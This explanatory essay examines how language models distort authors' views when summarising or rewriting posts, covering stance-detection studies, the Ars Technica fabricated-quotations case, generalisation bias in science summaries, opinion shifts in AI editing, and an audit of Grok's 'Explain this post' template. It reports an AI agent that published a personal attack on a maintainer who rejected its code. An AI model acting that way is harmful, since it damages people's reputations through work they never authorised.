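That 39.6% includes several small models and only covers exchanges with images. The text conversations in Li and colleagues' test look far easier for a strong model, because GPT-5.6 swapped favour and against in only 35 of them. Models can also read too much into a conversation. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025), which introduced the text conversations in that test, lists "over-reasoning" as a typical error, where a model infers a stance from a few cues.

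### The author's name and party

The account's name and biography, which a summariser usually sees along with the posts, can change how it reads them. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested this with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos. Some were vague, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Four models labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral on immigration, once with no party named and once with each of four parties named.

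By the researchers' more cautious estimate, naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. Ten human coders in an earlier experiment had shown the same tendency, but only for those two parties, while the language models also shifted for the two centrist parties. When the researchers analysed the coders and the language models with the same statistical model, naming the Greens raised positive answers by about 46 points for the language models and 22 for the coders. The newest models tested were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so the effect may be quite different today.

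The stated author of a statement can also affect how models rate it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that models gave the same statements lower agreement scores when the stated author was Chinese. Rating agreement is a different task from working out what the author believes. Errors that vary by party also don't always come from political bias. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports that manual checks often traced such errors to a misattributed stance instead.

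Using the biography to interpret a post is reasonable under Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that the author is a supporter before reading the post by how much likelier the post is from a supporter than from an opponent. Suppose that 80% of accounts with "Green Party member" in the biography oppose nuclear power, and that one of them writes a vague post that is three times likelier to come from a supporter. The odds of support rise from 20:80 to 60:80, or about 43%, so the author is still more likely to be an opponent. Without the biography, starting from even odds, the same post would give a 75% probability of support. A plain statement that is fifty times likelier to come from a supporter would make support the best guess in both cases, with a probability of about 93% when the biography is included.

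This may well produce the best guesses across all Green accounts. But the wrong guesses are about Greens who support nuclear power, who have the most reason to object to the summary.

Beck and colleagues tested giving a model this kind of information about real accounts. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the author's biography along with each tweet. On English tweets about Covid, this corrected 12% of the labels and introduced errors in 8%. On tweets about company mergers, it corrected 7% and introduced errors in 9%. For the German tweets, they also told models the author's profession or party and found no significant benefit.

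Adding up to ten of the author's other tweets corrected 14% of the Covid labels but made another 11% wrong. More than 90% of the newly wrong labels were "favour" or "against", and the researchers concluded that the extra tweets lead models to assign a stance to neutral tweets. A summariser always reads each post alongside others by the same person, so it may assign a stance to a neutral remark about a power station because of the surrounding posts.

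## The invented quotations at Ars Technica: rewording in place of copying

Even a model that reads every post correctly normally states the author's view in its own words. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica printed a model's wording in quotation marks, as though an author had written it. That author noticed and objected, which left an unusually good public record of what went wrong.

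### How the quotations got into print

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. He rejected a code change from an AI agent, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks with little supervision. A post on the agent's website then accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping, and Shambaugh described the episode on his blog.

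On 13 February, Ars Technica published Edwards and Orland's *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*, which attributed three two-sentence quotations to Shambaugh's blog. Shambaugh replied in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had written none of them. According to Ars Technica's *Retraction* (2026), the article went up at 2:40 in the afternoon and came down at 4:22. Two days later, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations. Benj Edwards, the senior AI reporter, took full responsibility, and the site had dismissed him by the end of the month.

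In *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Harrison Dupré quotes Edwards's explanation that he was working with a fever and trying out an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, that was supposed to extract passages word for word. When the tool failed, he turned to ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. He said that he and his co-author had written the article's text themselves.

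Shambaugh, whose blog blocks AI tools, had instead suspected that ChatGPT couldn't open the page and produced plausible quotations. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* combines the two accounts: the block stopped the first tool, and ChatGPT then made something up.

If ChatGPT had Shambaugh's post in its context, it reworded a real text; otherwise it made up the quotations without a source, much as Grok did when it printed an imitation of a server's reply for Micah Lee. The first quotation calls open-source maintainers "supply chain gatekeepers", and Shambaugh's post contains the phrase "supply chain gatekeeper". Few people would come up with that phrase independently, so ChatGPT probably had at least part of the post in its context. But that part may have come from Willison (2026), who had quoted the passage on his blog the day before.

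It's also unclear what Edwards asked ChatGPT to do. By his account, he asked a different tool for exact words, and that tool failed, so the case isn't good evidence that ChatGPT ignores requests to quote exactly.

### What the rewording changed

The table pairs phrases from the real post with phrases that Ars Technica printed. They are matched by subject because nobody knows which sentences, if any, the model was rewording. The real phrases come from Willison's and Techdirt's excerpts and from the copy of the post's opening in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

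| Shambaugh's post | Printed as a quotation |
|---|---|
| "an AI attempted to bully its way into your software by attacking my reputation" | "this creates a new form of pressure on volunteer maintainers" |
| "wrote and published a personalized hit piece about me" | "AI agents can research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale" |
| "presented hallucinated details as truth" | "Even if the content is inaccurate or exaggerated" |

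None of these reverses Shambaugh's view. A reader would reach the same conclusion from either column about whether he worries about AI agents attacking people.

The printed quotations weaken Shambaugh's claims. His real post describes something that happened to him, while the printed version says only that agents *can* do this sort of thing. His accusation that the agent published falsehoods becomes a remark about content that might be inaccurate. The tone also changes, from an angry person describing an attack to someone speaking on a conference panel. In Willison's excerpt, Shambaugh calls this "a real and present threat", but the last printed quotation only suggests that communities will need "tools and norms".

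Shambaugh complained that he had never written the words, but he didn't claim that they got his opinion wrong. He called them plausible and even reused a phrase from one of them, "persistent public record", to describe the damage the article had done. So a quotation can be entirely fabricated and still get the author's stance roughly right, which makes it hard to catch by asking whether it sounds like the author. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* more usefully looked for one of the quotations on the blog and didn't find it.

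### Why a model doesn't simply copy

The "find" function in a web browser searches the page for the characters the user typed, in the same order. It either finds them or reports no match, so it can't return a sentence that isn't on the page.

A language model has no separate procedure for quoting. If a user asks for their exact words, the model still generates the answer token by token. When the post is in the context, its next word usually gets nearly all of the probability, so a recent model will normally copy a short post without a mistake. The model also produces quotation marks because they are likely at that point in the text, and they don't switch it into a copying mode.

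Small error rates add up over longer passages. If a model copies each token correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it copies *n* tokens without error with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.999, it copies a 50-token post without error 95% of the time, but 1,000 tokens of posts only 37% of the time.

These numbers are invented, and real errors aren't independent. They are more likely where the author wrote something unusual, because there the model's prior favours a different word. This is usually harmless, as when a model corrects a typo. But "Nuclear is now the answer" is one word away from the more familiar "Nuclear is not the answer". A strong model with the post in its context would rarely make that mistake, but the consequences are bad when it does.

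If the post isn't in the context, the model has nothing to copy and generates every word from its prior. The result is roughly what a typical person in the author's position might write. This would explain why the Ars Technica quotations are so bland, since almost any open-source maintainer could have said them. Such a quotation reflects the author's views tolerably well if those views are typical, but an environmental campaigner who supports nuclear power is likely to get a quotation that opposes it.

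A product can guarantee exact quotations by having the model return only the ID numbers of the posts to show and having an ordinary program print the stored text. A program can also check a generated quotation by searching for an exact match in the posts. Exact copying doesn't fix a bad choice of posts, though. If the user quoted a sentence only to mock it, an exact copy of that sentence still misrepresents the user's views.

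### What gets lost when a text is shortened

Most summaries don't quote anybody, so rewording isn't a fault in itself, but it becomes one when the summary claims more than the original did.

In the largest study of this, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had ten models write 4,900 summaries of 200 journal abstracts and 100 full-length medical articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding. Each has an equivalent in summaries of posts (the example posts are invented).

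- A claim about a limited group can become a claim about a whole category. Linguists call a sentence like "children like sweets" a *generic*, and it leaves open whether some, most or all children do. In the same way, "Some of these old reactors should close" can become "The user thinks old reactors should close".
- The past tense can become the present. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. With opinions, this can produce an outright reversal. "I marched against nuclear power in 2011" may become "The user opposes nuclear power", which is false if they have since changed their mind.
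- A description can become a recommendation. An abstract that supported using the Mediterranean diet for certain patients became a statement that it "should be considered" as a preferred diet. A user who posts "The new reactor is six years late" may learn from a summary that they want the project scrapped.

An abstract in the study reported that two specific weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group and omitted the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

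The quotations at Ars Technica follow the same pattern. A single past event became a present-tense statement about AI agents in general, and the last one ends with something close to a recommendation.

Peters and Chin-Yee classified a text as generalised if at least one of its conclusions had any of the three features. By that test, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were already generalised. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries were generalised after a simple request and after one that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

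| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The second column is surprising because asking for accuracy made every model in the table except Claude worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this could resemble what happens when someone tells you not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test the idea. A more ordinary possibility is that the request led to longer summaries, which would have more chances to contain a generalised conclusion, and one is enough to count.

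An instruction can help in other settings, as Jeripity Venkata's instruction to answer only from the document did. It specified what the model should do, unlike "don't be inaccurate", which doesn't identify the details that matter. Peters and Chin-Yee make a similarly concrete recommendation that developers make models report results in the past tense. A summary of posts would then say "In 2011 the user opposed nuclear power", which remains true whatever the user thinks now.

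The odds of a generalised conclusion were also 76% lower at temperature 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7, which many people assume ChatGPT uses. Users of ordinary chatbots usually can't change the temperature.

### How much weight the study can bear

The paper's best-known claim is that model summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain a generalised conclusion. This figure is an odds ratio, which makes the difference in the number of summaries sound bigger than it is. In the table, the odds of a generalised conclusion are 65 to 35 for ChatGPT-4o and 20 to 80 for the original abstracts. The odds ratio is about 7.4, but ChatGPT-4o's rate of 65% is only 3.25 times the abstracts' 20%.

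The comparison with people used full-length medical articles and summaries of them from NEJM Journal Watch, which medical experts write for other experts. The models compared were GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The experts' summaries weren't significantly more generalised than the articles, so a writer can shorten a text without broadening its claims. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that a university press office might do worse than the experts.

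The paper also recommends Claude for summarising science, because none of the three Claude models tested differed significantly from the original abstracts. The evidence for the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is thin. It wrote 40 generalised summaries out of 100, and ChatGPT-4.5 wrote 41. The paper counts ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that overgeneralise, because its p-value was 0.047, and leaves out Claude 3.7, whose p-value was 0.064. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.) Neither meets the paper's stated threshold for that analysis, which was 0.025. The results for ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 are much more solid.

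Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones. The proposed explanation, which is plausible, is that people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable statements, so models learn to produce them. "Newer" here means the models of March 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on current models, so it is unclear whether the trend continued.

A more basic limitation is that many of these changes are harmless. Scientists often report findings in the present tense, and few readers would object to the sentence about coffee. The researchers judged only whether each claim went beyond the original, not whether the broader claim was justified. The share of summaries that would seriously mislead a reader must therefore be lower than their percentages.

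### News answers, and the step from articles to posts

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published a study in which 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant issue. People who want a figure for how often chatbots garble their sources tend to cite this one, but it includes other problems besides altered or misattributed quotations, so it doesn't show how often those occur.

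Earlier BBC research, which Peters and Chin-Yee cite, found misrepresentations in 15% of news summaries from GPT models, 17% from Perplexity, 27% from Copilot and 34% from Gemini. These aren't rates of altered quotations either, and the products have all changed a lot since.

News articles and scientific papers are longer and more explicit than posts. An abstract covers who took part, what the researchers did and what they concluded, often within a few sentences. A post may be three words and a link. In one way, posts are safer to summarise, because a single post has few conditions that a summary could leave out.

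But a summary of someone's views has to compress hundreds of posts, and the condition may be in a different post from the opinion. Suppose a user writes "Build more reactors" thirty times and explains only once that they mean reactors with permanent storage for the waste. A one-sentence summary will very likely say that the user wants more reactors and omit the condition about waste.

Long archives make this worse if the product summarises them in stages, first in batches and then by combining the batch summaries. Each stage can lose the condition. If each has a 90% chance of keeping it, the chance that it remains is 81% after two stages and 59% after five. The model that writes the final summary can't restore a lost condition, because the original post isn't in its context.

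## An experiment on edited posts: how a model's own leanings enter the text

A summary that drops a condition to save space can misrepresent both supporters and opponents of nuclear power. Rewording can also shift everyone's stated opinions on a subject in the same direction. Tsirtsis and colleagues looked for this kind of shift in models that edit people's posts for them.

### How the experiment worked

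The experiment used nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. Eight are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and have between 8 and 70 billion weights each. The ninth, GPT-5.6 Luna, is proprietary.

In one task, the models improved tweets from a 2016 test set about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. In the other, they turned one-sentence arguments from the web into posts. These arguments also covered abortion, as well as cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalisation, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The two tasks covered 13 topics in all. The requests were ordinary, such as "Improve the following post", and the system prompt included an instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning". LinkedIn offered its members a similar feature for more than two years before withdrawing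 it in 2026.

The researchers gave every text a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They used embeddings, the lists of numbers behind search by meaning, but instructed the embedding models to focus on stance. For each topic they averaged the embeddings of human-written texts labelled "in favour", did the same for "against", and computed how much closer a new text was to one average than to the other:

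score = e^(f/T) / (e^(f/T) + e^(a/T))

Here f and a are the text's cosine similarities to the "in favour" and "against" averages, and T is a constant that sets how much a small difference between f and a counts. With the invented values f = 0.62, a = 0.58 and T = 0.05, the score is about 0.69. The final score was an average across five embedding models, with the more accurate models weighted more heavily.

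The bias of an edit is the edited score y minus the original score x:

β = y − x

In one of the paper's examples, a feminist guesses in a tweet that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly". Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the tweet so that its author is "proud to stand up" for such a world and "unapologetically beautiful". The score rose from 0.704 to 0.965, so β is 0.261.

The main analysis keeps only edits that stayed on the author's side of 0.5, because people are unlikely to share a post that contradicts their views. Its results therefore contain no reversals.

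### The same push for supporters and opponents

Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open models, shifted tweets towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them towards "against". All six shifts were statistically significant. The other models mostly shifted tweets in the same directions, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no significant shift.

Suppose a model adds 0.1 to every score on nuclear power. A supporter's post moves from 0.70 to 0.80 and reads as more enthusiastic, while an opponent's moves from 0.30 to 0.40 and reads as less sure. A mild opponent's post moves from 0.45 to 0.55 and now reads as mild support. The supporter may well be pleased with the change, but both opponents have reason to complain.

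A constant push can't be quite right, because a post at 0.95 has no room to rise by 0.1. In the theoretical part of their paper, Tsirtsis and colleagues use a rule that avoids this problem. The edited opinion is a weighted average of the author's opinion and a point ν, towards which the model pulls every post:

y = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

With m = 0.8 and ν = 0.9, the supporter moves from 0.70 to 0.74 and the opponent from 0.30 to 0.42. The opponent moves further because they start further from ν. Every opponent above 0.4 crosses the midpoint, and no supporter does. The relationships the researchers measured aren't straight lines, but the reversals in their data were lopsided in much the same way.

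### The reversals that the main analysis leaves out

An appendix counts the edits that changed sides. The table shows a selection of topics for two of the models.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: favour to against | Gemma 3 12B: against to favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 0.5% | 27.3% | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
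| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

Reversals were more common where the main analysis had found a significant bias, and they mostly went in the direction of that bias. Including the reversals didn't change the paper's conclusions. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma on most topics. Its few reversals on atheism mostly went in the opposite direction from Gemma's, so the bias against atheism may not be common to all models.

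On nuclear energy, all nine models reversed opponents' views much more often than supporters' views. This pro-nuclear leaning therefore doesn't explain why a lifelong supporter's summary would read "opposes nuclear power". But a model that writes favourably about nuclear power may still associate environmentalists with opposition to it.

Some reversals are probably misreadings. One tweet about cracking ice includes the words "SO ALARMING" and ends with the hashtag "#climatechangehoax". Ministral 3 8B turned it into a sincere warning about Arctic ice with the hashtag "#ClimateAction", so it may have missed the sarcasm. Missed sarcasm doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 8B gave the hashtag "#ProChoice" to a tweet with the hashtag "#AbortionIsMurder".

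### Political leaning or cheerful tone

To measure the opinion each model expresses on a topic, the researchers had it complete the sentence "Regarding [topic], I believe that" and scored the result on the same scale. Across models and topics, this score correlated with the average bias at r = .41, so a model's expressed opinion accounts for about a sixth of the variation in how it shifts other people's posts (r² ≈ .17).

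Atheism is an exception, because the models express favourable views of it but their edits tend to shift posts against it. The paper doesn't explain why. It may be that editing makes posts more positive in tone, whatever their politics. Many of the paper's examples of tweets "against" atheism are warm religious messages, while those in favour mock religion, so a more cheerful version of either will sound more religious. This would also explain why Gemma's edits made tweets more favourable to both Clinton and Trump, which is hard to attribute to a political leaning.

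*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in tone. When three models revised student essays, words with positive associations became 37% to 54% more frequent, though negative ones increased too. But a cheerful tone doesn't easily explain why edits favoured gun control and opposed the death penalty. The models' own opinions seem a better explanation for those edits, and both causes may well operate at once.

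Models share many political leanings. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) used seven prompts to test whether nine models supported each of 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. Most models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. The researchers excluded cases where the answers conflicted too much between prompts, so the leanings they report are fairly stable. Given the correlation of only .41, though, a model's stated opinion is a rough guide to how it will change the opinions in someone else's post.

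### Could the scoring create the shift?

The scorer is a set of models that classified 86.6% of the tweets and 90.1% of the web arguments correctly. Random mistakes would add noise to the results but not bias them. A more serious worry is that the scores might reflect polish as well as opinion. If people who accept climate change write tidier tweets than people who deny it, tidying a denier's tweet will raise its score even if the meaning stays the same.

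As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues added political views to Gemma's system prompt, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to the liberal equivalent. The shifts changed as one would expect, and the push in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the instructions became more conservative. So the scores respond to real changes of opinion, but the check doesn't show that a purely cosmetic edit would score zero bias. The similar results for the web arguments are more reassuring on that point, because most of those sentences were already tidy.

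The reversal rates are less certain than the direction of the shifts. The scorer misclassifies about 7.5% of human-written texts on nuclear energy, so GPT-5.6 Luna's 10.8% reversal rate may include many posts that kept their original meaning. The score also measures the scorer's confidence that a text is in favour, which isn't quite the same as how strongly the author feels. A rise from 0.70 to 0.97 can mean that the post became more extreme, or only that it became easier to classify.

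Human readers also perceive AI-assisted writers differently. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote political paragraphs and then edited a model's version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without being told that AI might be involved. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident.

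### Stronger wording and one-sided wording

Röttger and colleagues measured extremity on either side of a question, whereas Tsirtsis and colleagues measured a push towards one side. The difference matters because one of the prompts in the editing experiment was to make a post "more engaging", which is almost a request for stronger language.

If editing only strengthened opinions, supporters' posts would rise and opponents' posts would fall by the same amount, so the average bias over a balanced sample would be zero. Suppose instead that supporters' posts rise by 0.20 and opponents' posts fall by 0.04. The average change, (0.20 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.08, is the shift toward support that both groups share. Half the gap between the two changes, (0.20 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.12, is the strengthening of each group's opinion. Stronger wording alone therefore can't explain the average shifts that Tsirtsis and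 colleagues found.

Strengthening is still a problem for anyone whose view was mild, and it's hard to prevent. When Röttger and colleagues added a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance, the distortion fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. Generating several drafts and choosing the one with the smallest predicted change reduced it to 3.4, but writers then liked the AI version less.

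The writers were a weak safeguard. They changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Just over half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. Some of them may have been right, because the model had expressed what they were struggling to say. Even so, a user who approves of a summary may be approving a more forceful version of what they wrote.

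A language model can change an argument even when asked only to correct grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and kept the conclusion but removed "perhaps".

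The paper reports that edits by all three models moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars. Its measurements track changes in meaning in general rather than stance, so the evidence for the political direction is mainly examples like this one. In the main comparison, the models also received a human expert's comments on each essay, some of them about content, but large shifts appeared without the comments too.

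In a separate study of 100 people, Abdulhai and colleagues found that participants who relied heavily on a chatbot wrote more neutral essays on whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people without one. Röttger and colleagues found the opposite tendency, but their models always received the writer's opinion in some form. People in the happiness study could ask for an essay without stating a view, and the model may then have supplied the balanced answer it gives by default. (They also chose how much to use the chatbot, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to start with.)

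### When the posts and the model's expectations conflict

Differences in set-up may also explain why older tests disagreed about whether models follow a text that contradicts their training. According to Jeripity Venkata, a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues found that models ignored the text about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed it about 96% of the time. Longpre's team swapped one name in a passage and changed nothing else, so the passage no longer made sense. Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

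Those models are now outdated, but the comparison suggests why a lone post that clashes with the rest of an account is at greater risk of being misrepresented than a consistent series. This is consistent with a 2022 study, also cited by Jeripity Venkata, in which models given 50 to 100 supporting passages fell back on memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time.

Newer models still have trouble interpreting text that contradicts their training. *Task Matters* told models to answer only from a passage, and GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its training than when the two agreed. When the task was only to copy the sentence containing the answer, the conflict hardly mattered. One implausible passage claimed that a dance party of tiny aliens had carved the grooves on a moon of Mars. Few political opinions are that surprising, so an unusual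 opinion would probably lower the score less.

Jeripity Venkata got much better compliance with a similar instruction, probably because that test stated the answer in one blunt sentence, while *Task Matters* used whole passages and questions that could require some inference.

Developers can't simply switch off a model's prior. Researchers have identified attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that seemed to specialise in either the context or the model's memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which the same heads changed roles when the conflict between context and memory changed slightly, so adjusting one of them may not reliably make a model keep to the text.

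### From edited posts to summaries

A model has less reason to strengthen an opinion when summarising posts than when editing them, because a summary reports on the user in the third person and nobody has asked for it to be engaging. But a summariser also has to choose what to leave out, combine posts that disagree, and infer views that the user never stated in one place, all of which give the model's prior more influence. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. The direction of a model's leaning may well carry over from editing to summaries, but the percentages in the table of reversals shouldn't.

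The closest evidence on summaries concerns groups of people. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how 18 models summarised the opinions of 300 Americans on each of ten policy questions. The summaries tended to under-represent minority views, and their quality depended on the order in which the model received the opinions.

That finding depends on an automatic judge, because rating so many summaries by hand would have been very expensive. Ratings from ordinary language models never reached a correlation of 0.4 with those of human participants, so the researchers trained a smaller model on human ratings, which reached about 0.48. At that level, the judge can still easily be wrong about an individual summary.

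Neglecting minority views is also different from favoring one side, since either side can be the minority. A model that does this when summarizing a single user's archive could omit the one post where the user says they changed their mind.

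## X's "Explain this post": how one instruction changes the answer

In the editing experiment, the models' own leanings shifted posts despite neutral instructions. An operator's instructions can also shift the answer. X's "Explain this post" button is an unusually well-documented example, because xAI published the text the button sends to Grok and researchers tested it guideline by guideline.

### What the button sends to Grok

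According to Know Your Meme's *Grok Explain This*, X added the feature in December 2024. Kumar (2024), in *Elon Musk’s X Working on A Grok Button for X*, quotes co-founder Greg Yang's advice to press it when "confused by a post or want to know more context". Users can also tag Grok in a reply, but then they write the request themselves. With the button, X's template is the whole request. Its four guidelines are these, three of them paraphrased:

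1. Include only directly relevant background that is surprising, informative, educational or entertaining.
2. Leave out the obvious.
3. "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective."
4. Use scientific studies and data, prefer peer-reviewed research, and be critical of sources to avoid bias.

"Based" is internet slang, especially popular on the political right, for an opinion that someone holds without caring who dislikes it. None of the guidelines mentions abortion or any other political topic.

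### What the audit found

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the template on tweets about abortion from the same 2016 test set they had used for editing. They kept only tweets that were still online, took at most one per account, and balanced the two sides, which left 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok 4.1 Fast explained each post five times, with three claims per answer.

Another model, GPT-5.4, labelled each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral. It saw the claim but not the post, so the post's stance couldn't influence the label. Its instructions included 15 labelled examples, several of them factual statements. A comparison showing that childbirth is more dangerous than abortion counts as "for", and a study that found more anxiety among women who had had abortions counts as "against". A claim can therefore "support" a post in this audit if it is the sort of fact the post's side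 would use, even if Grok endorses nothing.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post and only 4% opposed it. The researchers summarise the difference as a *support bias*:

support bias = P(pro-life claim, given a pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim, given a pro-choice post)

This measure would be zero if Grok supported both sides equally often. The estimate was 0.24, meaning that claims about pro-life posts were 24 percentage points more likely to support the post than claims about pro-choice posts were. The rates were roughly 59% for pro-life posts and 35% for pro-choice posts. Grok also contradicted pro-choice posts slightly more often, but a similar measure of that difference was only 0.04, so most of the imbalance was in which side Grok supported.

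The 95% interval for the support bias runs from 0.09 to 0.38, so the bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 1,170 claims concern only 78 posts, and the 15 claims about any one post tend to resemble each other, so the interval is wider than it would be for 1,170 independent claims. A rough calculation that treats every claim as independent gives an interval of 0.18 to 0.30. Treating each post as a single observation gives 0.02 to 0.46. The researchers' statistical model allows for the resemblance, and its interval falls between these two.

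### Leaving out one guideline at a time

The gap alone doesn't show that X's instructions caused it. The pro-life tweets may have raised more points that Grok could support with facts. Web searches may have returned more pro-life material, or Grok's training may have given it a pro-life leaning. GPT-5.4 may also have been quicker to label a fact pro-life than pro-choice.

To separate these explanations, Tsirtsis and colleagues repeated the whole procedure four times and left out a different guideline each time. The posts, model, search tools and judge stayed the same, so anything they contributed to the gap should have been there with or without the guideline. A change larger than chance would explain must then come from the missing guideline. (Live search results can change between runs, but it's hard to see why they would do so for only one guideline.)

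The third guideline, about "based insights" and mainstream narratives, mattered most. Including it raised the support bias by 0.20 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.28) and the bias towards contradicting pro-choice posts by 0.05. Without it, neither bias was statistically significant. No other guideline significantly raised both biases. The first made Grok's claims more neutral, and the fourth made them less neutral.

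The researchers estimated the change in bias directly. This is stronger evidence than finding a significant bias with the guideline and a non-significant one without it, because even a trivial change can move a bias across the significance threshold.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* attributes the change to the instruction to challenge mainstream narratives. That may be right, but the researchers removed the whole sentence, including "based", so the test doesn't show which words mattered. They also tried only five of the 16 possible combinations of guidelines. The result shows what the third guideline adds to the other three, but its effect alone could be different.

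It also doesn't explain why a guideline that never mentions abortion favoured one side of the abortion debate. Grok's training may lead it to treat the pro-choice position as mainstream, so that "challenging mainstream narratives" means searching for pro-life facts. If so, the same guideline could favour either side on another topic. On nuclear power, for example, Grok could treat either the environmental movement's long opposition or the more recent enthusiasm of many governments as the mainstream narrative.

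The template also told Grok to "remain objective" and avoid bias, but that evidently wasn't enough. Similarly, a request for accuracy mostly backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. *REFER* (2025) proposes a more concrete instruction for summaries of reviews. The prompt tells the model to work out how many reviews are positive and how many are negative, then represent them in proportion, instead of just asking for a "balanced" summary. For political posts, the model would need to count stances instead.

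### How much the audit shows about summaries

The audit covers one topic, one version of Grok and 78 old tweets. The button may also work differently from the published template. In July 2025, Willison noticed that a line xAI had blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts was missing from the history of its published prompts, which the company apparently updated by hand.

The biggest limitation here is that "Explain this post" adds background to a post and doesn't describe its author's views. A pro-choice author may reasonably object to an explanation full of pro-life facts, but Grok hasn't called them pro-life. If X used a similar guideline for account summaries, I'd expect Grok to dispute the author's opinions more often than it attributed the opposite opinions to them. This is a guess, because nobody has run this test on account summaries.

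The general lesson about instructions has better support. *Position is Power* (2025) argues that auditors should examine system prompts as a separate source of bias, alongside training data and the model's outputs. X's template shows why, because anyone who tested Grok with a plain "explain this post" would have missed the effect of the third guideline. The template isn't strictly a system prompt, since the researchers sent it as a user message, but X wrote it and the user doesn't see it.

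Even a test's "neutral" condition can include instructions of this kind. *Don't Change My View* (2025) used Grok 4's deployed system prompt, with nothing added, as its neutral baseline. That prompt already included the instruction to "trust your own knowledge and values".

### What the user's own wording presupposes

The user's request is also part of the instructions. Suppose that someone has written dozens of posts in favour of nuclear power and several complaints about its cost, and asks about them in one of three ways:

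- "Summarise my views on nuclear power" assumes that the posts contain views, but not which ones.
- "What do I really think about nuclear power?" hints that the posts are hiding something. The model may take the complaints as a sign of doubts that the author never expressed.
- "Why have I turned against nuclear power?" assumes both opposition and a change of mind. The easiest way to answer is to list reasons, and the complaints supply them.

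The wording can also change what the model searches for. According to xAI, Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions because, when a user asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said (quoted in Willison, 2025). Similarly, asking why someone turned against nuclear power could prompt the model to search only for posts critical of nuclear power.

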